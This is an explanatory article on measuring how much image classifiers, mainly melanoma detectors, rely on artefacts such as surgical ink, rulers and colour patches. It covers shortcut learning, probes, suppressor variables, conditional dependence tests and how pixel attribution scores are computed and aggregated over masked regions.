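# Measuring how much an image classifier relies on known regions such as ink markings and other artefacts

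## Skin markings, shortcuts and the tools needed to study them

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into categories. For example, it might sort photographs of skin growths into harmless moles and melanomas, a dangerous form of skin cancer. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from a large set of labelled examples. The labels don't show which part of a picture matters, so a network can reach the right answer by using something irrelevant that tends to appear with one label, such as a ruler or a line of ink beside the growth. If researchers know where the irrelevant feature is in the picture, they can measure how much the network's output depends on it.

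The problem became widely known through a study of the ink that dermatologists draw on skin. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler, Fink and colleagues, 2019) tested a classifier already approved as a medical device for the European market. It was a convolutional neural network, the standard type for images, trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images, which are magnified photographs of the skin surface. The team photographed 130 lesions (107 benign moles, or nevi, and 23 melanomas) with and without markings in gentian violet, a dye used in surgical pens. They then cropped the ink out of the pictures by hand.

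Sensitivity is the percentage of melanomas that the classifier flags as melanoma. Specificity is the percentage of benign moles that it leaves unflagged.

| Images | Sensitivity | Specificity | Benign moles wrongly flagged, of 107 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 |
| With ink | 100% | 45.8% | 58 |
| Ink cropped away | 100% | 97.2% | 3 |

Ink raised the classifier's melanoma scores, and false alarms more than tripled. Sensitivity rose from 95.7% to 100%, but this gain means little because it reflects the detection of just one more of the 23 melanomas.

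Cropping raised specificity to 97.2% (bottom row). Removing the ink alone should only have returned it to about 84%, the figure for skin that had never had ink on it, so cropping must have altered something else too. It may have removed other distractions around the lesion or made the lesion fill more of the frame. The top two rows are better for isolating the effect of the ink, although even there the team compared two separate photographs of each lesion, which may differ in other ways.

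In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) digitally added scale bars of six designs to one set of photographs, again of 107 moles and 23 melanomas, so that everything outside the bar stayed the same. Without a bar, specificity was 87.9%. Four of the designs lowered it to between 43.9% and zero, and at zero the classifier called every benign mole a melanoma. The other two caused no significant fall, so a ruler's effect on a network depends on what the ruler looks like.

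### How an artefact comes to predict a diagnosis

Artefacts are things in an image that are not part of what the classifier has to classify, such as ink and scale bars. *Reducing the Impact of Confounding Factors on Skin Cancer Classification* (Maron, Hekler and colleagues, 2021) lists hair, gel bubbles, colour charts, printed text and the dark corners left by a round lens as common in skin-image databases. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not everywhere people will use the model. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes shortcut learning as basing predictions on improper correlations in the training data. Ink becomes a shortcut only if it appeared more often with some diagnoses than with others in the training data.

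Winkler and colleagues suspected that the marked lesions in the commercial classifier's training set were mostly melanomas, but the model and its data are proprietary, so outsiders could not check. *Skin Deep Unlearning* tested whether such a skew could cause the bias by creating one in public training images. It deleted the images of benign lesions with markings, duplicated those of malignant lesions with markings, and adjusted the number of duplicates until its own network showed a bias of similar size on the 2019 photographs. A skewed training set is therefore enough to produce the effect, although this does not prove that it did so in the commercial product.

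Real collections become skewed unintentionally, partly because of clinical habits. Doctors use ink to mark planned biopsy sites, and they biopsy lesions that worry them. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* also mentions a theoretical risk that people are more likely to outline a lesion the more suspicious it looks. Doctors also have more reason to measure a growth with a ruler if it looks threatening. Other artefacts are associated with non-cancerous lesions. According to *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023), half of the non-cancerous images in one widely used collection contain a coloured patch.

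Pooling images from different hospitals adds another source of skew, independent of any doctor's suspicion. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) runs the largest public archive of dermoscopic images, which come from many hospitals with different cameras, routines and patients. If one clinic often leaves a plaster in the frame and contributes mostly benign moles, a plaster will predict "benign" in the pooled data for no medical reason. Bissoto (2024), in *Guiding Models to Mitigate Bias in Skin Lesion Analysis*, draws this situation as a causal graph in which disease features and artefacts both feed into the image. The graph also includes nodes for the underlying condition, the biopsy diagnosis and the hospital's imaging.

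The resulting associations are often weak. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.18 between rulers and melanoma and of 0.22 between a red colour cast and benign moles in the 2019 ISIC collection, on a scale where 0 means no linear association and 1 a perfect one. To vary the strength of an association, the researchers pasted the outline of a microscope lens into a chosen share of the melanoma images and trained a network on them. They then compared its accuracy on test images with the same artefact and on clean ones. Accuracy was 0.2 percentage points higher with the artefact when 10% of the melanoma training images contained it, and 7.0 points higher when 90% did. Networks can therefore rely on a shortcut to different degrees, and weak reliance barely changes accuracy.

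### Why a test set from the same source hides the problem

Developers usually set aside a random part of their images before training and test the finished network on it. A random split leaves the same associations in both parts. If ink accompanies melanoma in the training images, it accompanies melanoma in the test images too, so a network that relies on the ink is scored as diagnosing correctly. *CAMEO* (2026) recounts an extreme case from earlier work by Bissoto and colleagues, who found that classifiers for skin images stayed accurate even after the lesion was removed from the images.

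Maron and colleagues trained networks to tell melanomas from moles on a collection called HAM ("human against machine"), then tested them on held-out HAM images and on images from elsewhere. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 89.4% on the HAM images and 57.6% on the others, where guessing would give 50%. Much of the drop came from one Portuguese hospital's photographs, most of which have black corners. On these the networks flagged nearly all melanomas but also most moles, giving a specificity of only 30.9%. After the team cropped the corners off, specificity rose to 65.8% and sensitivity barely changed. They concluded that the networks had probably learned to associate black corners with melanoma, but noted that cropping also changes the resolution and can cut into the lesion.

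Testing on outside images does not always expose a shortcut. Maron and colleagues trained other networks on ISIC images, and these seemed sound, scoring 80.0% on held-out images and 77.6% on those from elsewhere. But when the team cropped the black corners from the Portuguese photographs, the share of melanomas that the networks caught fell from 82% to 67.5%, so the corners had been helping them. An external test set that contains the same artefact as the original can also overstate a model's performance. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) points out that even when an external test reveals a failure, it does not show which regions of the image are responsible.

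### Outputs, masks and attribution maps

Finding the region requires understanding the classifier's output, which is a score for each category. The scores are usually scaled to behave like probabilities and add up to one. The category with the highest score is the prediction, and that score is the model's confidence. A melanoma classifier with two categories can report only the melanoma score and flag the lesion when it passes a fixed threshold. High confidence doesn't guarantee a correct prediction, and in the 2019 study, ink raised the melanoma scores of benign moles, making the classifier more confident in a wrong answer.

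Unlike sensitivity and specificity, AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on where the threshold lies. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold, and the area beneath it equals the probability that a randomly chosen melanoma gets a higher score than a randomly chosen mole. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. In the ink study, AUROC was 0.969 without ink, 0.922 with it, and 0.993 after cropping. The decline with ink was mild compared with the 38-point loss in specificity, because ink lifted the scores of moles past the threshold but most melanomas still ranked above most moles. The decline was probably also smaller because every image in the marked set had ink. In an ordinary clinic, inked moles would be ranked against uninked melanomas, and AUROC could fall further. AUROC alone may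 therefore understate the effect of an artefact that shifts all scores in the same direction.

A mask is a second image of the same size that marks each pixel as inside or outside the artefact. Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, made masks for the 25,331 images of the 2019 ISIC collection. For ink, people met to agree on how to tell surgical ink from debris, then outlined every mark by hand in image-editing software, and three reviewers inspected the results. The team found ink in 621 images (about 2.5%), rulers in 3,445 and darkened borders in 9,187.

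Drawing masks by hand is laborious, so researchers often use a segmentation model, a network trained on example masks to draw new ones. Wegley and colleagues did this for hair and rulers, and people corrected the output where necessary. In an ink study, the segmentation model would receive a photograph and return the pixels it classifies as ink. Its mistakes would affect any measurement that uses its masks, even though it plays no part in the diagnosis.

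An attribution map is meant to show how much the ink located by the mask matters to the classifier. It scores each pixel by how much that pixel contributed to the classifier's output. Many papers call it a saliency map, and it is called a heat map when shown in colour over the photograph. The simplest method, which Winkler and colleagues used in 2019, calculates the gradient for each pixel, which is how fast the melanoma score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Their heat maps pointed to the ink as a source of the false alarms. Other methods can give different maps for the same network and photograph.

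### From looking at heat maps to measuring

The common practice is to inspect heat maps one at a time and judge whether the bright areas fall on the lesion. *Global Saliency* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2019) criticises this as subjective and limited to explaining single images. Two people can disagree over whether a bright area at the edge of an ink line is worrying, and neither has a number to compare with another model's. The map may also mislead. *CAMEO* reports that Grad-CAM++, a popular attribution method, responds strongly to sharp, high-contrast edges and so kept highlighting a ruler in the upper right corner of HAM images. A viewer cannot tell from one such map whether the classifier uses the ruler or Grad-CAM++ is just responding to its edges.

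Checking the maps by eye is also slow. At ten seconds a map, one person would need about 70 hours to go through the 2019 ISIC collection, and would have to start again with every new model. People therefore look at a sample, which can miss rare cues. If 2.5% of images contain ink, someone who opens 50 maps at random has a more than one in four chance of seeing no ink. Software can group similar maps, but a person must still inspect the groups to find out what they mean, as Achara and colleagues note of an early method of this kind. They also warn that averages over a whole dataset can hide a pattern that occurs in only some of the images. For ink, this means computing the average only over images that contain ink, separately for each diagnosis.

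Two kinds of measurement give a number instead of relying on the viewer's judgement. For the first, Pfau and colleagues added up the attribution scores of the pixels inside the ink mask in each image, then averaged the totals over a dataset. This leaves the photographs unchanged and works on any collection with masks, but any fault in the attribution method or the mask affects the result. The second is an editing test, used in the ink and ruler experiments, in which researchers remove, replace or add the region and record how the classifier's output changes. This measures the classifier's behaviour directly, without an attribution map, but the edit can change more than the region it targets, as cropping did when it raised specificity above the level for skin without ink.

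## What it means for a classifier to rely on a region

People who say that a classifier "uses" ink may mean several things, and evidence for one often doesn't support another. The table lists five of these claims. For each of the first four, it gives a case where that claim is true but the claim in the next row is false.

| Claim | Meaning for ink | True here, although the claim below is false |
|---|---|---|
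| Presence | Some images contain ink. | A clinic marks every lesion before photographing it, so ink is equally common on moles and melanomas. |
| Association | Ink is more common with one diagnosis than with another. | Ink accompanies melanoma in the archive, but software crops every picture to the lesion before the network receives it. |
| Encoding | The network's internal layers carry information about whether there is ink. | Early layers respond to the purple lines, later layers discard the information, and the melanoma score stays the same. |
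| Dependence | The melanoma score would change if the ink did. | Ink raises every score by 0.02, which never takes a mole past the threshold. |
| Error | The dependence makes some predictions wrong. | |

Strictly, a classifier relies on a region if its output depends on that region. Anyone can check without a model whether the region appears in a set of images and whether it is associated with a label. The classifier's errors depend partly on where people use it.

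Dependence on ink requires encoding, because information about the ink has to pass through the layers to reach the output. Dependence can occur without association, since a network trained on images without ink may still give strange scores when ink appears, because the lines resemble something else it learned to respond to.

A classifier can also depend strongly on a region without this causing errors until the images change. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, pasted a colourful patch onto every benign skin photograph in a training set and onto none of the malignant ones. The network trained on these images classified 99% of test images correctly when the patches followed the same pattern. On test images without patches, its accuracy fell to 51% because it called 96% of the benign lesions malignant.

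### Encoding is not use

Researchers often train a linear probe to find out what a network encodes. They run images through the trained network, record the activations (the numbers that one of its layers produces) and train a simple second classifier to predict an attribute, such as the presence of ink, from those numbers. If the probe succeeds, the layer encodes the attribute, but the network may not use it to classify images.

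*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution Representations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduced OSCAR, a method for comparing which regions different models rank highest. Its experiments compared networks trained on skewed and balanced versions of the same data. One task was to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The skewed training set had 4,975 blond women and 25 blond men, with the numbers reversed for other hair colours. A probe on the second-to-last layer could tell men from women with an AUROC of 0.982 for the skewed network and 0.972 for the balanced one. The networks differed far more in their accuracy on the worst combination of hair colour and gender. The skewed network classified only about 21% of those images correctly, and the balanced network did substantially better.

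The "balanced" set of faces still had only 1,374 blond men, against 2,500 images in each other group, so some of the gender information may have remained useful. The chest X-rays allow a cleaner comparison because their balanced set had exactly 2,500 images for each combination of sex and diagnosis. The probe scored 0.924 on the network trained on skewed data and 0.909 on the one trained on balanced data. With a different network design, balancing lowered the score more, from 0.877 to 0.758, which is still far above chance.

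The probe had detected sex or gender along one direction in the layer. Achara and colleagues also removed that direction, and the predictions barely changed, even for the skewed networks. The researchers suggest that these networks rely on signals spread over many directions. If so, a probe can succeed by finding a direction that contributes little to the prediction.

A probe can even give a high score to an artefact that was absent from the network's training images. Rane and colleagues trained a network on skin images after discarding every picture that showed the outline of a microscope lens. They then pasted the outline into between 10% and 90% of the melanoma images in the test data and applied a probe. The probe's score for the outline rose as more melanoma images contained it, reaching 12% of the total across all the artefacts and diagnoses tested. Concept activation vectors, which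 measure how the output responds when activations move in the direction associated with an artefact, also gave the outline high scores. These scores resulted from the pattern in the test images. If only melanomas have the outline, a layer that separates melanomas from other lesions also provides information that a probe can use to predict which images contain the outline.

The researchers' own method, ICON, avoids much of this by making artefacts compete with the diagnosis. It starts from the variance of a layer's activations, meaning how much they differ from image to image, and divides this total among the possible explanations:

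share of ink + share of rulers + … + share of the diagnosis + unexplained share = 1

To find the shares, ICON finds the weighted combination of all the listed artefacts and the true diagnosis that varies most closely with some combination of activations. It then repeats the search on what is left. Within each combination, it attributes any variance that the variable with the largest weight shares with weaker ones to that variable. If ink appears only on melanomas, ICON will usually attribute the difference between the two groups to the diagnosis, and attribute to ink only what the diagnosis cannot explain.

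ICON gave the outline a share below 1% in the last two layers of the clean network, which had never seen it. As the team trained networks with the outline on a growing proportion of melanomas, its share at the output rose from about zero to 43% of the variance that ICON could explain. Comparing layers showed directly that a network can encode the outline without using it. The early layers encoded it in both the clean network and a network trained with the outline on 40% of melanomas, but it faded about four layers before the output in the clean network and persisted to the prediction in the other.

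ICON gives shared variance to the stronger variable, which prevents false alarms but can hide a weak reliance on ink when the ink correlates closely with the diagnosis. The method also assumes that layers encode artefacts linearly, and it can score only the artefacts on its list. Rane and colleagues inferred from the training data that the outline did not affect the clean network's output, but the outline was unfamiliar to the network and could still disturb the scores. They recommend confirming ICON's findings with other tests.

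### Dependence on something that predicts nothing

A region that influences the output may still hold no information about the diagnosis. Suppose a classifier receives two measurements from each photograph. The first, x₁, is how dark the lesion looks, which combines a signal s that differs between melanomas and moles with the dimness of the room, k. The second, x₂, is how dark a white ruler looks, which depends only on k. Melanomas and moles are equally likely to be photographed in a dim room, so k is independent of the diagnosis.

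| Photograph | s | k | x₁ = s + k | x₂ = k | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, bright room | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Melanoma, dim room | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Mole, bright room | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mole, dim room | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The lesion's darkness alone is not enough for a diagnosis, because a melanoma in a bright room and a mole in a dim one both measure 2. The ruler alone is useless, since it is dark in half the photographs of melanomas and half the photographs of moles. But subtracting the ruler's darkness from the lesion's recovers the signal exactly, so the best rule is x₁ − x₂. This rule gives the ruler a weight of −1, as large in magnitude as the lesion's weight of 1. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same pair of equations to show why weights don't reliably show which inputs carry information.

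Statisticians call a variable like x₂ a suppressor. It does not predict the target by itself, but it improves predictions by helping to remove noise from another variable. A suppressor's weight can be larger in absolute value than that of the informative variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) derives the best weights for two noisy measurements, only one of which carries a signal. If their noise has variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the weights are 0.70 for the informative measurement and −0.71 for the other.

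Ink could also act as a suppressor. It adds dark pixels to a photograph, so a network that judges lesions partly by their darkness would do better if it recognised the ink and discounted it. An attribution map might then mark the ink as important, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network was using ink as a shortcut. Preventing the network from detecting ink could make its diagnoses worse.

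Researchers disagree about whether an attribution method should give a suppressor any credit. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes two meanings of importance: influence on the model's decision and a statistical relation to the target. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) adopts the second, so a feature can be important only if it is associated with the target. Many common methods fail by that standard because they credit suppressors, and Haufe and colleagues list plain gradients, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients among them. But crediting a ruler that acts as a suppressor is correct if the question is whether the ruler affects the score. It would be wrong to conclude from that credit that the ruler predicts the diagnosis in the training data. *Feature salience* (2026) examines this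 distinction with watermarks that are sometimes tied to the label and sometimes not.

Suppressors also show that "dependence" can mean two things. If someone dims the lights, the lesion and the ruler both look darker, the two changes cancel, and the score stays the same. If someone darkens only the ruler's pixels in the finished photograph, nothing offsets the change, so the score changes by the full amount. The output is unrelated to the ruler's brightness across natural photographs, but it still depends on the ruler's pixels. An editing test detects this dependence on the pixels, including in combinations of ruler and lesion that no camera would record.

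### Comparing images with the same diagnosis

*Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features* (Reimers, Penzel and colleagues, 2021) defines reliance statistically. A classifier uses a feature if its prediction still depends on that feature once the true label is fixed. For ink, this means comparing predictions for melanomas with and without ink, and doing the same for moles. The approach needs neither attribution maps nor edited images.

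Unless images are compared within the same diagnosis, a classifier that ignores ink can appear to rely on it. For example, a test set might contain 100 melanomas, 60 of them inked, and 100 moles, 10 of them inked. If a classifier ignores ink and gives every melanoma a score of 0.9 and every mole 0.1, inked images will average 0.79 and the rest 0.35, only because more of the inked ones are melanomas. Within each diagnosis, the difference between inked and uninked images is zero.

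The team ran three tests of conditional dependence and counted a feature as used if at least two were positive. In the simplest test, they subtracted each diagnosis's average from both the feature and the prediction, then checked whether the remainders were correlated. They shuffled the values a thousand times and counted the real correlation as significant if it was larger than 99% of the shuffled ones. The other two tests can also detect nonlinear relationships.

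They applied these tests to 23 classifier outputs, 15 from separate networks and eight from a single ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks. As a check, they included four features that should hardly matter, such as the lesion's angle in the picture and the handwritten digit its outline most resembles. According to the paper's text, two of the 92 combinations of output and feature were positive, but its detailed results contain three. Two of the three involve the image's number in the ISIC archive. These may not be false alarms, because images from the same source have consecutive numbers, so the number partly identifies the source.

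The tests also flagged features that should not influence a diagnosis: the area covered by colourful patches for 22 of the 23 outputs, the patient's age for 20, skin colour for 14 and sex for four. They flagged the asymmetry and border of the lesion, which dermatologists do consider, for all nine networks that the team had trained to detect melanoma in this way. The counts vary somewhat with the set of models. In slides about the same study, Reimers and colleagues report that 29 of 32 outputs used the patches. These include five of the ensemble's eight outputs, whereas the paper reports all eight.

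These results show that the feature and the prediction are associated among images with the same label. Concluding that the classifier uses the feature requires a strong assumption, which is that everything else in the image is independent of the feature, so only the classifier could connect it to the prediction. Reimers and colleagues acknowledge that meaningful features are not independent of the rest of the image. Suppose one hospital often inks its moles and also has a camera that makes skin look redder. A network that responds to redness but not to ink will still give inked moles different scores from other moles. Erasing the ink would not change those scores, but the network would still count as using ink under this test.

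This doubt applies to the finding on patches. More than 9,000 of the 10,000 images in that test came from one study of moles in children, and every image with a patch was benign. Benign images with patches may differ from other benign images in the patient's age, the patient's skin or how the photo was taken, and any of these could affect the score. The result for age has a similar problem, because age is not a region of the picture. The networks must have responded to something that accompanies age, such as body hair.

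The test can also miss dependence. In the ruler example, the score is 2 for every melanoma and 0 for every mole, however dark the ruler is. The score does not vary with the ruler once the diagnosis is fixed, so the test indicates that the classifier does not use the ruler. Darkening the ruler's pixels would show that it does. Reimers and colleagues note that the method also cannot detect a feature that changes individual predictions but leaves their overall distribution the same.

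In *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler (2025) criticise the yes-or-no answers of their earlier conditional dependence method and argue for changing the image instead. They draw on the theory of causation, which shows that observations alone generally cannot answer questions about interventions. They trained one network on ordinary pictures of cats and dogs and two others on sets in which fur colour almost determined the label, then used an image-editing model to darken a dog's fur step by step. Both biased networks changed their answer along the way, while the unbiased one kept calling it a dog. But the unbiased network's score also moved, by an average of about 0.010 per step, compared with 0.011 for the biased ones. Two networks can therefore depend on a feature to a similar degree even if only one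 makes errors because of it.

### When the missing artefact is the cue

If most melanomas in the training images are marked with ink, a classifier may learn that ink suggests melanoma, or equally that an image without ink is probably benign. If the classifier reports a single melanoma score, both mean that the score is higher with ink than without. But summing an attribution map over ink pixels does not measure the effect of absent ink. The classifier could miss an unmarked melanoma because the ink is absent, yet the attribution inside the ink mask would sum to zero because the mask is empty.

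Hesse and colleagues call this an encoded absence. They say a unit encodes the absence of something if adding that thing to the image lowers the unit's activation. A unit encodes the absence of ink when it has a negative connection to an ink detector and a positive connection to something else, so it is active when the other thing is present and ink is not. Such units seem to be common in ordinary networks. In one standard network, the team took the images that most strongly activated each unit in the last layer before classification, and covered a corner of each image with the kind of patch that activated that unit least. Average activation fell from 2.98 to 0.94, but only to 2.68 with random patches.

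Their experiment with skin images shows how a region score can miss the problem. The first network had learned to associate colourful patches with the benign class. They trained a second with a standard remedy for shortcuts, a penalty on any attribution to the patch for the benign output. They trained a third with the same penalty and another on attribution to the patch for the malignant output, computed on the same benign images. The table shows accuracy on three kinds of test image, and the share of attribution that fell inside the patch when patches followed the training pattern.

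| Training | Attribution inside patch | Benign, no patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, patch added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 40% | 4% | 99% | 0% |
| Penalty for the benign output | 8% | 66% | 88% | 17% |
| Penalty for both outputs | 7% | 74% | 88% | 43% |

The first penalty cut the patch's share of attribution from 40% to 8%, but adding a patch to malignant images still reduced accuracy from 88% to 17%. The patch no longer pushed the network's predictions towards "benign", but its absence still pushed them towards "malignant". The third network had almost the same attribution share, 7%, but classified malignant images with a patch correctly more than twice as often.

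To reveal the network's dependence on the absence of a patch, Hesse and colleagues took a benign image with a patch and explained the malignant output instead of the benign one. The patch received a negative score because it lowered that output. This approach works only if some of the images contain the artefact and the attribution method keeps the minus sign, which many methods discard. The calculation roughly doubled the computation needed to train with a penalty. Penalising both outputs brought average accuracy on images without patches to 81%, the same as for a network trained on unbiased data. The researchers conclude that this removed the bias, but the last column of the table suggests that much of it remained, since adding a patch still halved accuracy on malignant images.

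## From pixel scores to one number for a region and a dataset

A figure such as "40% of the attribution fell inside the patch" depends on how the attribution method scores each pixel and on how researchers combine the scores. Different choices can make ink appear more or less important than the lesion, even for the same network and photographs.

### How attribution methods score pixels

Attribution methods explain one output at a time, usually the logit of a chosen category (its raw score before the network scales the scores to behave like probabilities). In the formulas below, f(x) is that output for an image x, xᵢ is the value of pixel i, and aᵢ is the pixel's attribution score.

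The plain gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, can be zero for a pixel that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though changing the input to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Ink that has pushed a melanoma score to its maximum could get almost no gradient for the same reason.

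Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value:

aᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

If the output were a weighted sum of the pixels, this product would be exactly what pixel i adds to the total. In a neural network, the gradient describes only the effect of small changes, so the product is an approximation, and it still fails where the function is flat.

Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, noticed that many pixels get positive scores for several categories at once. Their competitive version of gradient times input calculates a map for every category. It keeps a pixel's score for the chosen category if the score is positive and no other category's is higher, or if it is negative and no other category's is lower. All other scores become zero. For example, if a network predicts melanoma and an ink pixel scores 0.03 for melanoma, 0.01 for mole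 and −0.01 for wart, the method keeps the 0.03. If a pixel scores 0.02 for melanoma but 0.05 for mole, the method sets its score to zero.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, compares the image with a baseline x′, an image that stands for the absence of content and is often completely black. It moves from the baseline to the image in small steps and averages the gradients along the way:

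aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ on the straight line from x′ to x

In the flat example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full change in the output. The method needs between 20 and 300 calls to the network for each image.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and passes it backwards through the layers. Each unit divides the amount it has received among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

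Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here xᵢ is the activation of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the weight connecting it to unit j, and Rⱼ is the amount that unit j has received. If unit j has received 0.6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they get 0.4 and 0.2. Some variants add a small constant to the denominator to keep it away from zero, and others give more weight to positive contributions. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can produce different maps for two networks that give identical outputs for every image, because it depends on how the layers compute the output.

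The method introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016) works on a late layer of the network instead of on the pixels. That layer holds a set of feature maps, which are coarse grids showing where in the image various learned patterns occur. Grad-CAM weights each feature map Aᵏ by αₖ, the average gradient of the output over that map, and adds them up:

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph. In many standard networks, a photograph 224 pixels wide produces a 7 by 7 grid. Each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, so a thin line of ink gets much the same score as the skin beside it.

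### When pixel scores add up to the output

An attribution method has completeness if its pixel scores add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline:

Σᵢ aᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

For methods without an explicit baseline, the right-hand side is just f(x).

Integrated gradients has this property because the change in output along the path equals the accumulated slope, which the chain rule splits into one term per pixel. LRP has it because each layer passes on as much relevance as it receives.

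Gradient times input gives scores that sum to the network's output only in special cases. Gupta and Arora prove that this holds for networks that use ReLU and have no biases, which are constants that units add to their inputs. Multiplying every pixel by a positive number λ also multiplies the output by λ, so f(λx) = λf(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to λ and setting λ to 1 gives Σᵢ xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ = f(x).

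A two-pixel example shows how a bias breaks this. Let f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), with both pixels equal to 1, so the output is 1. Each pixel has a gradient of 1, so gradient times input gives each a score of 1, and the total is 2 instead of 1. For integrated gradients with a black baseline, the gradient is 0 on the first half of the path and 1 on the second, so each pixel gets 0.5 and the total is correct. LRP also gives each pixel 0.5, since they contributed equally.

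Most real networks have biases. Gupta and Arora took a randomly selected image, computed maps for different categories in a standard network, and found that the sum of the scores rose roughly in line with the logit. They conclude that gradient times input is approximately complete up to a scaling factor, but have no theory to explain why. Comparing ink scores across a dataset requires the scaling factor to be the same for every image, which their plot does not establish because it covers only one.

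The competitive version is further from completeness because it deletes scores. Gupta and Arora argue from a simplified model with random numbers that a substantial part of the total remains, which they call "some kind of approximate completeness". Pfau and colleagues cite them as suggesting that the competitive method satisfies completeness in practice. That claim is stronger than the evidence, since the plot was for the version without competition.

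Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey which methods have completeness. The table combines their classification with Gupta and Arora's results.

| Method | Do the pixel scores add up? |
|---|---|
| Gradient | No |
| Gradient times input | Only for linear models and for ReLU networks without biases |
| Competitive gradient times input | Not exactly, because it deletes some scores |
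| Integrated gradients | Yes, to f(x) − f(x′) |
| LRP | Yes, to f(x), apart from small losses in some variants |
| Grad-CAM | No |

Completeness puts the pixel scores in the same units as the model's output. If the melanoma logit is 4 points above the baseline and the ink pixels' scores add up to 1, ink accounts for a quarter of the difference, and the other pixels' scores must add up to 3. In a photograph where the logit is 2 points above the baseline, the same ink total accounts for half. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) makes the general point that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of a score. Without completeness, an ink total of 1 may represent different amounts of output in different photographs, so averaging the totals would mix units.

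Completeness fixes only the sum of the scores, which can be divided among the inputs in many ways. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the function f = x₁ × x₂, where both inputs are 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each input 0.5. With a baseline of (1, 0), it gives the first input 0 and the second 1. Both sets of scores sum to 1, as completeness requires, but they differ because they are measured from different baselines.

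The baseline is especially important for ink because ink is dark. With a black baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for a black pixel, so black ink scores zero however strongly the network depends on it. Gradient times input has the same problem. *Feature salience* tested how much the coding of brightness matters by reversing it, so that dark pixels had high values. With the usual coding, a pale watermark raised the scores in its area for all five methods tested. With the reversed coding, it lowered them for LRP with the small constant and for Gradient SHAP, a relative of integrated gradients, and in most cases for integrated gradients too.

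Researchers can instead use the average training image or a blurred copy of the photograph as the baseline, or average the scores over many baselines. The averaged scores add up to the output for the photograph minus the average output for the baselines, as *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) explains. Repeating an ink measurement with a black and a white baseline is a simple way to check whether the conclusion depends on the choice of baseline.

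### Region scores for one image

Let S be the sum of the scores inside the mask and m the number of pixels there. Let A be the sum over the whole image and n the number of pixels in it.

| Region score | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | S | How much attribution the region gets in total |
| Mean per pixel | S / m | How strong the attribution is at a typical point in the region |
| Share of the total | S / A | What proportion of the image's attribution lies in the region |
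| Ratio to the image average | (S / m) / (A / n) | Whether the region gets more than its area would predict |
| Top-pixel percentage | Top-scoring pixels inside the mask / all top-scoring pixels | How much of the strongest attribution lies in the region |
| Rank | Position when regions are sorted by mean or sum | Whether the region scores higher than other named regions |

Pfau and colleagues used the mean and the top-pixel percentage in their ink study, and *Feature salience* used the ratio for watermarks. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) used the share for artefacts in medical images. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025) used the mean and the rank to compare many named regions at once.

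These scores can differ for a single picture. Suppose that in a 100-pixel photograph, every pixel in a given region has the same attribution score.

| Region | Pixels | Mean per pixel | Sum | Share of total | Ratio to average | Percentage of top 10 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ink | 10 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 37.5% | 3.75 | 100% |
| Lesion | 40 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 50% | 1.25 | 0% |
| Skin | 50 | 0.002 | 0.10 | 12.5% | 0.25 | 0% |
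| Whole image | 100 | 0.008 | 0.80 | 100% | 1 | 100% |

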